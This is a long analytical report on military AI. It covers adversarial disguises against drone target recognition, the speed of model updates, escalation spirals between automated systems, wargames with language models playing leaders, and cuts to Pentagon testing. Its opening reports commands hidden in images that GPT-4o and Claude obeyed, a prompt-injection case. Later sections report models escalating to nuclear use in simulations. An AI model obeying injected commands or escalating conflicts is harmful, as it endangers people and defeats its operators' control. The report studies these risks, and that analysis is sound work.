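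Cheung reports that Chinese researchers hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and that the same method worked on models from two companies, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, which obeyed the commands. Cheung gives no success rates, and these models are now old. None of these experiments compared target-recognition models that two armies had built on the same public base, so they cannot show how many attacks on a public YOLO model would also fool a Russian or Ukrainian version of it.

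### Reducing the exposure, and the cost

Fine-tuning makes a model differ from its public base, and secret training data make the differences harder for an opponent to guess. Ukrainian developers retrained open-source models intensively on classified battle footage, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone, Breaking Defense reported in 2025. An opponent who tests paint on the public model would therefore be testing on an earlier version of the model in use. But much of the secret footage shows the opponent's own vehicles, and RAND's image test shows that attacks can succeed without access to the training data. Secrecy also has a drawback for the owner, because allies and outside testers can't check the secret data.

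Combining several kinds of sensor, as RAND recommended, helps even against an opponent who has a perfect copy of the camera's AI model. But extra sensors add weight, use power and cost money. A Hornet can carry about 5 kg, of which the warhead can take 4.5 kg, leaving little for other equipment. It normally uses two daylight cameras, and Russian reports in early 2026 described only experimental use of a thermal camera, according to Shumlianskyi.

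An army can also give different drones different models, so that one successful attack doesn't disable the whole fleet. Suppose model A normally detects 80% of targets and an unrelated model B detects 70%. The enemy then finds a disguise that cuts A's detection rate to 8% but B's only to 56%.

| Fleet | Detection normally | Detection against the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| All model A | 80% | 8% |
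| Half A, half B | 75% | 32% |

The mixed fleet's detection rate is 5 percentage points lower in ordinary conditions and 24 points higher against the disguise, so it does better on average if the enemy disguises more than about 17% of targets. This comparison leaves out the cost of training, testing and updating two models. The models also need to differ substantially, since two fine-tuned versions of the same YOLO release might both miss the disguised trucks.

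### The claim that equal adoption cancels out

If both armies adopt equally good AI at the same time, their gains might cancel out and leave the balance unchanged. The update model from the discussion of adaptation time supports a limited version of this claim. In that model, the average hit rate depends only on the ratio of R, the time an update takes, to C, the time between the enemy's changes of tactics.

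| Who becomes twice as fast | C | R | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42 days | 28 days | 35% |
| Both sides | 21 days | 14 days | 35% |
| Only the army updating its drones | 42 days | 14 days | 55% |
| Only the enemy changing its tactics | 21 days | 28 days | 15% |

When both sides double their speed, the stale period still takes up two-thirds of each cycle, but when only the enemy does, every update arrives too late. If the enemy changes tactics only in response to each update, the four averages are 51%, 51%, 60% and 41%, so equal gains in speed still cancel out. An army that falls behind still loses in this version, but it loses less.

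The calculation assumes that AI speeds up both activities by the same proportion, which is doubtful. In the earlier example of a 28-day update, most of the time was spent noticing the problem, collecting footage and distributing the new model, and AI does little to speed these up. If it cut labelling from four days to one and made training almost instant, R would fall to 24 days. If the enemy also used the same AI, with a copy of the drone's model, to find new disguises in 28 days instead of 42, the average hit rate would drop from 35% to about 24%. If this happened to both armies, neither would gain on the other, but hiding would become easier for both.

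Access to the same AI may also help cyberattackers more than defenders. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites an American developer's report from September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview, a restricted American model. Defenders can download the same model to look for flaws, but if they repair 98% of 500 vulnerable computers, an attacker can still target the other ten. Defenders do have some advantages, such as access to their own source code, so the balance could differ between networks.

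### Data and industry

Even identical models would have different value to armies with different data. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre in Ukraine's defence ministry, told Reuters that the system with more data and a better understanding of them will gain the advantage. He expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues, as each side links its AI into a single network (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). Tsvok runs the programme that this view supports, but there is evidence for it. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War thought that Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, could give Ukraine an advantage in training AI, while Russia was still trying to build a comparable system.

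The second half of Tsvok's statement, about understanding the data, may be the more important. By October 2025 Ukraine had over two million hours of combat drone footage, but much of it came from cheap analogue cameras. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told DroneXL that software could distinguish a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. Old footage may also contain no example of a tactic that appeared this week. A data advantage probably helps most when it shortens R by getting new footage of failures to engineers sooner. Tsvok told The Strategist that AI in Delta detects roughly 70% of enemy hardware in about 2.2 seconds. Without a false-alarm rate, it's hard to say how useful that is.

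Russia has ways to catch up. One Russian product, Mushtra-E, automates the cycle of collecting data, retraining a model and sending it back to drones, using only the owner's footage. However, observers described its maker, Kronshtadt, as close to bankruptcy by August 2025, according to CSIS.

Production can also outweigh better software. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the more sophisticated Lancets. At a 35% hit rate, 2,200 drones would hit 770 targets. An opponent whose drones hit 55% of the time would need 1,400 to match that. Ukraine's production is limited partly by a Chinese ban on selling it key drone parts, while American-designed chips keep reaching Russia despite sanctions.

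### Equal forces in a faster war

When both sides halve their cycles, the average hit rate stays at 35%, but over 84 days the enemy changes tactics four times instead of twice, and engineers have to issue four updates instead of two. If one update in ten has a serious fault that testing misses, the expected number of faulty updates doubles. Engineers also have half as long to test each update.

AI can raise the number of attacks as well. If each army launches 1,000 drones a day and hits with 35%, each loses 350 targets a day. If automation lets the same number of operators launch 3,000, each loses 1,050. The ratio of losses is still one to one, but an army with fewer soldiers and vehicles to begin with will run out sooner. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* identifies speed as the greatest gain from AI in the war, and describes Russian drone swarms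 and Ukrainian AI interceptors that adjust to each other while people mostly watch. That description may exaggerate how common such duels are. (Whether systems that react to each other also escalate is a separate question, which crisis simulations address.)

Civilians can be worse off even if neither army gains an advantage. In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven Russian V2U drones left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and began coordinated attacks. If Ukraine fielded an equally autonomous drone, the armies might be evenly matched again, but people near the front would face mistakes by both sides' drones.

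## When two AI-enabled forces react to each other

Suppose one army's surveillance software sends drones toward any radar that switches on, and its opponent's air-defence software switches on more radars when more drones approach. Both rules are sensible, and both systems could pass every test their owners run. When the systems meet, each one's response triggers the other's, so the numbers of drones and active radars keep rising. Within minutes, both headquarters could see what looks like the start of an attack on a border that had been quiet.

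Tests miss this because an army rarely has its opponent's current software to test against. It tests against recordings, its own units playing the enemy, or a simulated opponent, and none of these reacts quite as the real software does. Even a captured copy would lack later updates. Once both systems are in the field, each becomes part of the other's environment, so an update to one causes distribution shift for the other, even if nothing else on the battlefield changes.

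A spiral between two systems differs from a fault in one system and from deliberate escalation. A fault needs no reaction from enemy software, as when a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile in 2003. In deliberate escalation, a leader decides that a larger attack is worth the risk. An investigator with good records could help tell the three apart by replaying the event in simulation with one side's activity held steady. A fault would still appear, but a spiral would die down. The record of orders would show whether anyone had chosen to escalate. Real crises may mix the three, for example if a faulty sensor starts a spiral that a leader then decides to continue.

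### A reaction model

A small model shows when such a spiral stops by itself. Let x(n) be one side's activity in round n, such as the number of drones in the air, and let y(n) be the other side's. Each side's next activity is 1, its routine level, plus a fraction k of the other's last activity:

x(n+1) = 1 + k × y(n)

y(n+1) = 1 + k × x(n)

In the 1930s, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson used related equations to study arms races. If both sides start at zero, their activity is always equal, and after n rounds it is (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k).

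| Round | Activity if k = 0.8 | Activity if k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 57.3 |
| Eventually | Settles at 5 | Keeps growing |

When k is below 1, each reaction is smaller than the change that caused it, so the increases shrink; above 1, they grow. A test of one system could easily miss this difference. Against a scripted opponent whose activity stays at 1, the system with k below 1 would respond with 1.8 in every round and the one with k above 1 would respond with 2.1, so neither would show growth.

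If the two sides have different values, a and b, activity settles when a × b is less than 1. A system with a value of 1.1 is therefore stable against an opponent with 0.5, and its activity levels off at about 4.7. Its owner might reasonably conclude that it is safe. If an update then raises the opponent's value to 1.1, the product becomes 1.21 and activity on both sides grows, even though the first system has not changed.

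These values are illustrative. Real forces run out of drones, and their reactions also depend on what they think the other side intends, which the model leaves out.

### Speed, limits and pauses

In this model, speed determines how much happens before a person can step in, but not whether activity grows. At k = 1.1, activity passes 100 in round 26. If each round takes a day because staffs must read reports and issue orders, that is nearly four weeks. If software completes a round every minute, it is 26 minutes, and at one round a second it is 26 seconds. An officer who needs ten minutes to understand the situation would find activity at 16 if rounds took a minute, but would be much too late if they took a second.

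Adding a delay to each reaction gives people more time, but activity still grows if k stays above 1. A hard limit stops the growth, and can do so even if only one side has it. If one side's software never goes above 8, the other side levels off at 1 + 1.1 × 8 = 9.8. The limit is hard to choose because one that is too high allows a battle before it takes effect, while an enemy who learns of a low one can plan an attack too large for the limited system to answer.

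A human pause helps only if people use it to change something. If both sides ground their drones after round ten and then restart the same software, activity is back at 16 ten rounds later. If they keep going but reduce k to 0.5, activity falls from 16 to 9 in the next round, then to 5.5, and eventually to 2. Even if only one side reduces its k to 0.5, activity eventually falls to about 3.3 on that side and 4.7 on the other. A joint pause would need some channel between the two militaries, such as the "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" proposed in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

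### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets provide a well-documented case of automated systems reacting to each other. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points from its opening level and recovered most of the loss within minutes. According to a joint report published that September by American market regulators, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

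High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. An automatic safeguard then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. The contract's price stopped falling and began to recover, although the prices of many individual shares kept swinging for several more minutes.

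Researchers have disputed how much of the fall the selling program caused. Still, the episode shows that programs can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, and that even a very short pause can help.

The comparison with war has limits. No authority can halt both armies the way one exchange could halt trading for everyone. Exchanges also later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but a missile strike can't be reversed. Low prices attract buyers, which pushes a market back toward normal, and nothing restrains fighting as dependably. However, ships and aircraft take minutes or days to move, while orders to buy and sell take milliseconds. Physical distance may give commanders time that traders did not have, except where armed systems are already close together.

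### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND used a wargame to explore how autonomous weapons might affect a crisis between conventional forces. Players signaled resolve and commitment through the autonomy settings they chose for their systems. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation.

This result is especially worrying because autonomy can serve as a signal. A force that gives a machine more freedom to fire can look determined because it has less room to back down. But this also shortens each round of reaction and removes the pause in which a person might have noticed a mistake. The players chose the settings deliberately but did not intend the escalation that followed. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

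A single exploratory game can show that this path to escalation is plausible, but not how often a real crisis would follow it. RAND recommended more wargames and more work on the theory.

### Language models in the leaders' seats

With language models playing the leaders, researchers can run crisis games many times. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight nations over 14 turns, with the same model playing all eight in each run. The researchers did 150 runs, ten for each combination of five models and three scenarios. In each turn the nations chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

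All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over a run. The escalation was often sudden. In a scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of its actions in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual safety training, chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time.

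In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, playing all eight nations. Average escalation fell by 48% when they made the model's output less random, and by 57% when they told it to consider de-escalation before acting. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that simple settings matter a great deal, but they applied each change to all eight nations. A government can only instruct its own model, so a more useful test would have applied the changes to only one nation.

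*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis in the Taiwan Strait. An American AI-enabled weapon misfires and causes casualties among Chinese maritime militia, and the experts, working in 48 teams, had to recommend a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for each setup. The researchers assigned China's posture and no model played China, so the experiment could not produce escalation between two AI systems reacting to each other.

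GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Among other differences, the two newer models let the AI weapon pick targets more often than the experts did. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the models chose, which is a serious weakness in a model used to predict a particular leader.

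### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, reacting to each other over many turns. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. In every turn, both sides wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. They moved at the same time, and their actions did not have to match their announced intentions.

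At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and 76% of games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes. The table counts both sides of each game between identical models, so each model has 14 results.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached full nuclear war | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | Nuclear use on turn 4, game over on turn 7 |
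| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | Crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 1, game over on turn 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 40 turns, with nothing beyond nuclear signalling |

Games between identical models varied. The game between two copies of GPT-5.2 was the only one of the 21 without nuclear use, while the game between two copies of Claude was one of the fastest to escalate. Each of these pairings met only once, and the scenarios differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about shared models in general.

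Threats usually failed to make an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

Payne also built accidents into the games, which sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. About 86% of games had at least one. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme action that was already very high on the scale. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once.

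GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under deadlines shows how an opponent can move outside what an AI has seen before. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. In one 12-turn game, Claude had a commanding lead on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to follow up an earlier nuclear threat was a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. The earlier turns were a poor guide because they contained no example of GPT-5.2 facing certain defeat with no time left. Payne acknowledges that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

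### Later experiments

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a simpler game, which makes the causes easier to isolate. In 320 games, players repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing. The study tested four models, apparently using the same model for every player in a given game. War broke out in 65% of games with two players, 81.3% with three, and 100% when two players knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds. When two players could exchange public messages, war broke out in 42.5% of games, even though the messages were not binding.

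However, 51 of the 52 wars in the basic version began in the first round, when the players had no earlier move to react to, so these wars came from expecting the worst. Limits on reaction speed would not have prevented them, but communication before the first move might have. The rate of war also varied greatly by model. Across all versions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet, which had no wars in the basic version.

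*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, with no opponent. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their roughly comparable answers, far less often than Payne's games might suggest. Both studies included GPT-5.2. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is consistent with the idea that repeated interaction and a goal of winning make models escalate more.

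The answers were also unstable. When the same escalation question was asked five times with the options reordered, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. The language of the prompt can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models made one decision after nine fixed rounds of escalation. Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. An army that uses a few trial runs in its own language to predict how its opponent's software will behave could therefore be badly wrong.

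### Do these games measure states or software?

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises through wargames, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that such experiments provide data on language models, not on the people who make decisions in a war. Traditional wargames are useful because players bring professional habits, tacit beliefs and attitudes to risk, then explain their choices afterwards. Cohen goes further in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026), doubting that even a model that matched human decisions would capture how odd people are.

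Panda and Reddie suspect that the escalation comes partly from the models' training texts. Public writing on nuclear strategy contains many threats and displays of resolve, but much less about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in official statements, because deterrence depends on opponents believing their threats.

The rules of the games may be responsible instead. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran three versions of a border-crisis game between two nuclear powers, only a few times each. In the first two, the models set their own goals, wrote their moves freely and avoided war. In the third, the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson acknowledge that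 so few runs can't establish whether the goal, the freedom to write moves or the model itself made the difference. They propose a few hundred runs with one model that vary these factors separately.

The model that decides what happens can distort a game too. In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, a separate copy of GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences of each turn for all the nations. If such a summary describes an ambiguous patrol as an attack, the players can't tell that it was anything else. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among five ways such games can fail, and argues that no such game should inform policy without an auditable safety case.

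Because of these objections, the 95% figure can't be used as the chance that a real crisis turns nuclear. The objections are weaker when applied to military software, because a model's own tendencies matter if a staff uses it to propose responses. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models could still shape the options that leaders see. A realistic experiment would therefore put people with AI advisers on both sides, instead of models commanding entire countries.

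### Could AI steady a crisis?

Better information might make both sides calmer. Suppose an enemy prepares an attack on one day in 1,000, and a warning system catches 95% of these preparations but raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days, it raises about 10 correct alarms and 500 false ones. If AI cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, about 10 false alarms remain, so roughly half of all alarms are correct. Commanders would react to far fewer harmless movements, which means a smaller k in the reaction model.

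CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* makes a version of this argument and reports a 2023 experiment. Twenty-nine people, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Only one of the two groups knew how advanced the rival's AI was. The groups' first-round choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and military moves.

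That is mild evidence against the idea that the mere presence of AI makes people reckless. But each group had only about 15 players, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the shares making a given choice differed by about 50 percentage points or more. The rival also followed a script, so its software could not react to the players. Some participants did worry that the rival's AI might classify their extra surveillance flights, meant to provide warning, as preparations for war.

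CSIS also argues that software trained on past data would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. This should reduce false alarms but may also cause the software to miss a real attack.

Better intelligence can be dangerous even when it is accurate. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a RAND group's concern that faster analysis and more sensors could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and its rival can find 60, 40 would probably survive a surprise attack. If AI lets the rival find 95, only five would survive. The country would then have a strong reason to disperse its launchers early or fire them on warning of an attack, even if the rival wants the information only for reassurance.

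Reliable defences could give leaders time to check an alarm. If an enemy can destroy 80 of a country's 100 aircraft on the ground, the country is under pressure to launch them at the first warning. With defences that stop 90% of the incoming missiles, it might lose only about eight and could wait before launching. Shooting down a drone also gives the other side less to react to than bombing the base it came from.

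The same defence can make attacking first more attractive. If a country could destroy 80 of its rival's 100 missiles in a surprise attack, it would face 20 in return, and a defence that stops 90% of them would let only two through. Defences around airfields and launchers are more likely to keep a crisis stable than defences that protect a country from retaliation after it strikes first. Both sides would also need good reason to trust the defences around airfields and launchers, even against new decoys.

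## Competitive pressure to deploy early

More testing would catch some faulty updates and some of the reactions that run out of control, so one might expect cautious armies to insist on it. A common argument holds that rivalry prevents this. It has four premises:

- A rival is adopting military AI.
- An army that falls behind risks defeat.
- Testing a system against new tactics takes time.
- Each side would rather test properly, as long as the other did too.

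If all four premises are true, both sides field less-tested systems and end up worse off than if both had waited. The evidence is much stronger for some premises than for others.

### A choice between testing and rushing

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to test a new system fully or rush it into service. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each state.

| | B tests | B rushes |
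|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. Rushing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both rush and get 2, although each would get 3 if both tested.

The score of 4 assumes that the rushed system works. If rushed systems often fail on unfamiliar tactics, the 4 might fall to 2.5. If B tests, A then does better by testing too (3 against 2.5), and the same holds for B. But if either side expects the other to rush, it does better by rushing too (2 against 1). If A thinks B will test with probability p, testing gives A an average of 1 + 2p and rushing gives 2 + 0.5p. Testing is better only if p is above two-thirds, so two states that both prefer mutual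 testing may still rush if each doubts that the other will test.

Suppose a state that rushes against a tester gets 4 if its system works and 1 if it fails. If the probability of failure is q, the state gets 4 − 3q on average. When q is above one in three, this is less than the 3 it would get by testing, so mutual testing is stable. The tester may also do better than 1 when its rival's weapons fail. If that also raises the tester's average above the 2 it would get by rushing too, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

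Which of these games two states are in depends on how often hastily fielded systems fail when they first face a new tactic, how long a head start lasts, and who suffers when a system fails. Opposing forces in Ukraine take six weeks on average to counter a new technology, which suggests that many head starts are short. But a government convinced that it faces a prisoner's dilemma will rush to deploy even if it is mistaken.

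### When haste has paid

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes several failures of rushed or inadequately tested weapons. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War before testing was complete, and lost more of the aircraft to engine problems than to enemy fire. In Vietnam, marines had to rely on hastily fielded M-16 rifles that were prone to failure. The Switchblade attack drone did poorly in Ukraine because its initial tests had not prepared it for heavy jamming.

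Soldiers have also died because equipment arrived late. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, writes that delays of several years in supplying mine-resistant vehicles led to hundreds of American deaths in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Fast deployment sometimes succeeds. A small company won a contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and it was flying in combat less than a year later.

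Ukraine has cut its testing and approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This works because the drones are cheap and plentiful, and a pilot usually controls them. An army can't discard an air-defence network so easily, and it can't undo an attack on civilians.

These examples illustrate Steckler's argument but can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They suggest that the same two states could be in a prisoner's dilemma over cheap piloted drones, while mutual testing would be stable for fully autonomous weapons.

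### Does falling behind mean defeat?

There is good evidence that rivals are adopting military AI. Russia and Ukraine both use it at the front, and Chinese purchasing documents show serious interest in it, though they reveal little about how well the systems work.

It is harder to show that an army risks defeat by adopting AI later, though American officials often speak as if the risk were obvious. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force as saying it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". This argument is persuasive for defence against drones that already exist, because an army without such a defence will certainly lose people and equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*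 adds that a Pentagon with fewer staff could end up with too few people for its old way of working and no AI tools for a new one.

Steckler judges that faster targeting did not bring strategic success in the war with Iran. An American intelligence official said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the Maven system could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. Steckler also draws on research by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding, who argue that military advantage depends on how well an organisation can absorb and spread a technology, as well as on inventing or buying it. If they are right, being a few months late with a new model is much less dangerous than being unable to use it across the force.

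Steckler thinks the United States could lose its military edge by adopting AI slowly, and that an army may not have time to catch up once a major war begins. But he includes testing and training among the things that must be ready before the fighting starts, so his argument supports starting early more than testing less.

### How much of the delay comes from testing?

Weapons testing can take years, but some of that time goes to fixing the faults the tests find. The THAAD missile-defence system began testing in 1995, and the US Army did not field it until 2008. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the early test failures.

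Testing is only one of eight kinds of barrier that Steckler identifies. The others are technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, the difficulty of integrating new systems into units, and the human decisions needed to carry out each mission. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by August 2025. Two officials involved mainly blamed bureaucracy, including old contracting methods and a selection committee that may have lacked technical expertise.

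*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that permission to run software on a military network can take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey, no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting it in under six months. The review for this permission assesses the risk that the software poses to the network, not whether the software works. Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional security approval the default for AI models that change often, but keep a separate evaluation of whether each one works.

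Suppose a project needs 12 months for security approval, six for contracts and three for tests against new tactics. Dropping the tests would save three of the 21 months, while halving the time for security approval would save six. An army in a hurry can therefore save time elsewhere, so speed and testing conflict less than the argument from competitive pressure implies. The conflict is much greater for Ukraine's developers, who have already removed most of the other delays.

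### Hegseth's memo of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the official American case for speed in a 9 January 2026 AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". He wants the department to treat learning speed as a weapon and to measure its cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables".

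The department must therefore have the latest commercial AI models ready for military use within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a main criterion for buying models. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. Seven "pace-setting projects" must report monthly on how quickly they deploy and revise their systems.

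Faster updates help against an adaptive enemy, as the earlier model of update times showed, and Hegseth wants to update systems "faster than the enemy can adapt". Two of the projects could also improve testing. Swarm Forge brings combat units and technology companies together to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Ender's Foundry develops simulations meant to keep the United States ahead of opponents who use AI.

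Hegseth's memo orders metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, use and effect on missions, but none specifically for how a system performs against unfamiliar tactics. A project could update its target-recognition model every week, report excellent cycle times and still fail to recognize targets disguised in a new way. The measure of mission effect might eventually reveal this, but probably only after the system had failed in combat.

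Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he does not define alignment. The word could have its technical meaning in AI research, making a system pursue what its designers or users intend, or it could mean getting offices and policies to agree. The organisational reading fits the paragraph, which is about how fast the department learns, and elsewhere in the memo Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that match each other. But the memo is an AI strategy, its next paragraph is about AI models, and many readers would take an unexplained "alignment" in its technical sense. The technical reading seems somewhat more likely, though the text doesn't settle the matter.

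Neither meaning covers the problem of new enemy tactics. A model can faithfully pursue its user's aim of finding trucks and still miss a striped one. President Trump's later memo on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), separates pursuing the user's aim from coping with unfamiliar conditions. It defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour toward given objectives, which is close to alignment in the technical sense, and "robustness" as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".

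Hegseth's comparison of risks is also very broad. It is probably right for a tool that drafts routine paperwork, where a person can correct the errors, but it is much less convincing for a drone that chooses its own targets.

### What has happened to American testing

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of weapons before troops depend on them. Hegseth ordered deep cuts to this office in May 2025, months before the AI memo. His order described some of its work as redundant and as slowing the fielding of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Former defence officials objected that the Pentagon would lose independent oversight.

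The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has published the most precise figures, in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| | Before the cuts | Just after | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes overseen | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | – | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

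After the cuts, the office went from about three programmes per civilian post to nearly four, even though it had removed a third of the programmes from its list. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Troops could therefore receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

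CBS News reported that the cuts also stopped the office's work with its main outside analysts. Those analysts, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, manage a repository of digital test data that the Pentagon relies on, and GAO has asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository. GAO also asked whether new rules should guarantee oversight of fast-track programmes, which are a natural route for a system that the Pentagon wants quickly.

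This is good evidence that the United States has reduced independent testing while trying to speed up, but weaker evidence that foreign rivalry was the cause. Hegseth cited duplication as well as speed, and according to Steckler, the Pentagon cut about 8% of its whole civilian workforce in 2025.

The Pentagon has also moved more slowly than the January memo promised. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that it had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and had not explained their status. The department's AI assurance office had started to write clearer testing procedures in the spring, then lost staff. Congress had also authorised an AI testing sandbox, a team to evaluate models and a committee to oversee them, but the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for setting up all three. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI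 risks, so the article is not a neutral source, but its claims about missed deadlines are specific enough for the Pentagon to rebut if they were wrong.

Kane and Chaudhry also cite 2024 tests in which Maven correctly identified 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has changed a lot since then, and no newer public figures show whether it now matches human analysts. Without a current comparison, officials can't know how much accuracy, if any, they lose by relying on it to work faster.

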